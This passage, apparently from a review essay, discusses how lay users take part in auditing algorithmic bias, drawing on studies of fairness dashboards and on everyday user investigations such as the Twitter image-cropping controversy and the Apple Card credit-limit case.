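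A follow-up, *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), gave people even more freedom. It asked 26 people without AI expertise to decide which characteristics to check in the same credit data, how to check them, and how much inequality to accept. Participants chose a much wider range of characteristics than the law protects. They used different metrics for different characteristics, and some preferred to design their own metrics.

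These studies give a good idea of what people value once someone has explained the options. They are less informative about what people would choose if they fully understood the metrics, because the EARN study didn't test whether participants understood them. Eight of its 18 participants found the tool mentally taxing, and one called comparing the metrics "mind-twisting". Given how FairAware's users scored, some of the 18 may have chosen a metric that doesn't measure what they thought.

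### Biases that users found by themselves

All these tools need a company to supply its data, but users sometimes find biases without its help. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) collected 15 cases of what they call "everyday algorithm auditing," in which people notice and investigate a harmful algorithm while using it.

The best-known case began in September 2020, when a Twitter user posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague. Twitter's software, which automatically cropped large pictures, showed only the user, who was white. He swapped the positions of the two faces and got the same result. Thousands of people joined the discussion, and many ran their own tests.

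One Twitter user put Barack Obama at one end of a long picture and the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other. Twitter's cropped preview showed McConnell at whichever end he was placed. Someone suggested that the software might be selecting his red tie over Obama's blue one, so the user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. This sensible test required no knowledge of the algorithm. One pair of politicians can't show how often the software chooses white faces over Black ones, but many people trying different pictures can at least show that the first result wasn't due to chance.

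Twitter said it had tested its cropping algorithm for bias before using it. After the complaints, it promised to rely less on the algorithm and give users more control over cropping. Shen and colleagues think companies miss such problems because their testers don't use a product in all the ways the public does, or don't have the experience to recognise a harm. They cite a team that spent months removing racial and gender biases from software that describes pictures. The team learned only after releasing the software that it was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches".

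User investigations don't always succeed, even when the suspicion is reasonable. In 2019, someone noticed that Twitter had cropped a picture of two women and two men in a way that cut off only the women's heads, but hardly anyone joined in and little came of it.

They can also attract far more attention than their evidence justifies. From about 2011, small businesses accused the review site Yelp of hiding their good reviews after they refused to buy advertising. Owners compared their experiences on Yelp's forum, and the dispute led to hundreds of lawsuits, but nobody proved the accusation. Guests on Booking.com correctly worked out that the site never gave a hotel less than 2.5 out of 10, even if they chose the lowest mark for everything. That case got little publicity, although the site later changed its scoring.

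Shen and colleagues started from cases they already knew and found others through news and social media, so their collection can't show how often users succeed in finding bias. Several of the people who started these investigations were also far from typical users, including professors and a researcher who specialised in algorithmic bias.

Later work supports the general idea. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes behavioural studies in which DeVos and colleagues examined why users are often so good at finding harms that expert-led audits miss. Researchers have since begun looking for ways to use this ability.

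Twitter's cropping was unusually easy to investigate, though. Anyone could test it for free as often as they liked, and everyone could see the results. A loan applicant can't apply 50 times under different names, and doesn't know what happened to the other applicants. In one of the 15 cases, a technology entrepreneur found that his Apple Card limit was 20 times his wife's, although she had the better credit score. He could compare the limits only because they were married, and one couple can't show how a lender treats women in general.

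### Whose job it is to find bias

People who want users to take part have two main arguments. The first is that experts have no special authority on what is fair. Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that affected people should have an equal say with experts in whom to protect, how to measure fairness and how much inequality is acceptable. A developer can't learn from technical training whether a 5-point gap between young and old applicants is tolerable.

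Affected people also notice problems with a system. A job seeker who learned to manage a budget while caring for a relative knows that the form has no place for that experience. And she may want to challenge her own result, whatever the averages show. Kolářová and Schmude want institutions to do the routine checking but individuals to be able to trigger a review. The EARN team that proposed a second check after a complaint had a similar idea.

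The strongest objection to these tools is that finding bias takes a lot of work. FairAware's participants earned £9 an hour, but a real job seeker would be unpaid. If she applied to 40 employers and spent 17 minutes on each one's dashboard, she would spend more than 11 hours in total. In the study, 22 of the 70 participants said they felt overwhelmed in some way, and most of those 22 were job seekers. It also seems unfair to expect the people a system may be harming to test it for the company that profits from it.

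A company could also use such a tool to avoid responsibility, by publishing a dashboard and arguing that there is no bias because nobody has complained. The lack of complaints would be weak evidence, since 28 of FairAware's 70 participants failed to name the right group even though the researchers had planted the bias and the dashboard was designed to reveal it.

False confidence is also a problem, especially in group decisions, where someone who confidently misreads a metric may persuade the others. Verheyden and colleagues recommend adding short quizzes to these tools and giving more weight to the opinions of people who understand the metrics. They also warn that a confident user who has only glanced at a dashboard doesn't provide the "meaningful human oversight" they think the EU's AI Act requires.

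The quizzes are a good idea, but weighting opinions by the results is risky. It could give less weight to the views of the people a system treats worst, if they have less education or are less fluent in the language of the test. Someone who can't define consistency may still be right that the system ignores her skills. Understanding matters much more when a person claims that a number shows discrimination than when she says which kinds of treatment she would consider unfair.

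The case for having companies and independent auditors measure bias seems much stronger than the case for leaving it to users, because companies and auditors have everyone's results and can spend weeks on the problem. HR employees differ from job seekers in that their employer can pay them to learn a tool and use it regularly. The burden on users is a reason not to depend on them, but it doesn't justify ignoring users who do find something or withholding group results from those who want to look.
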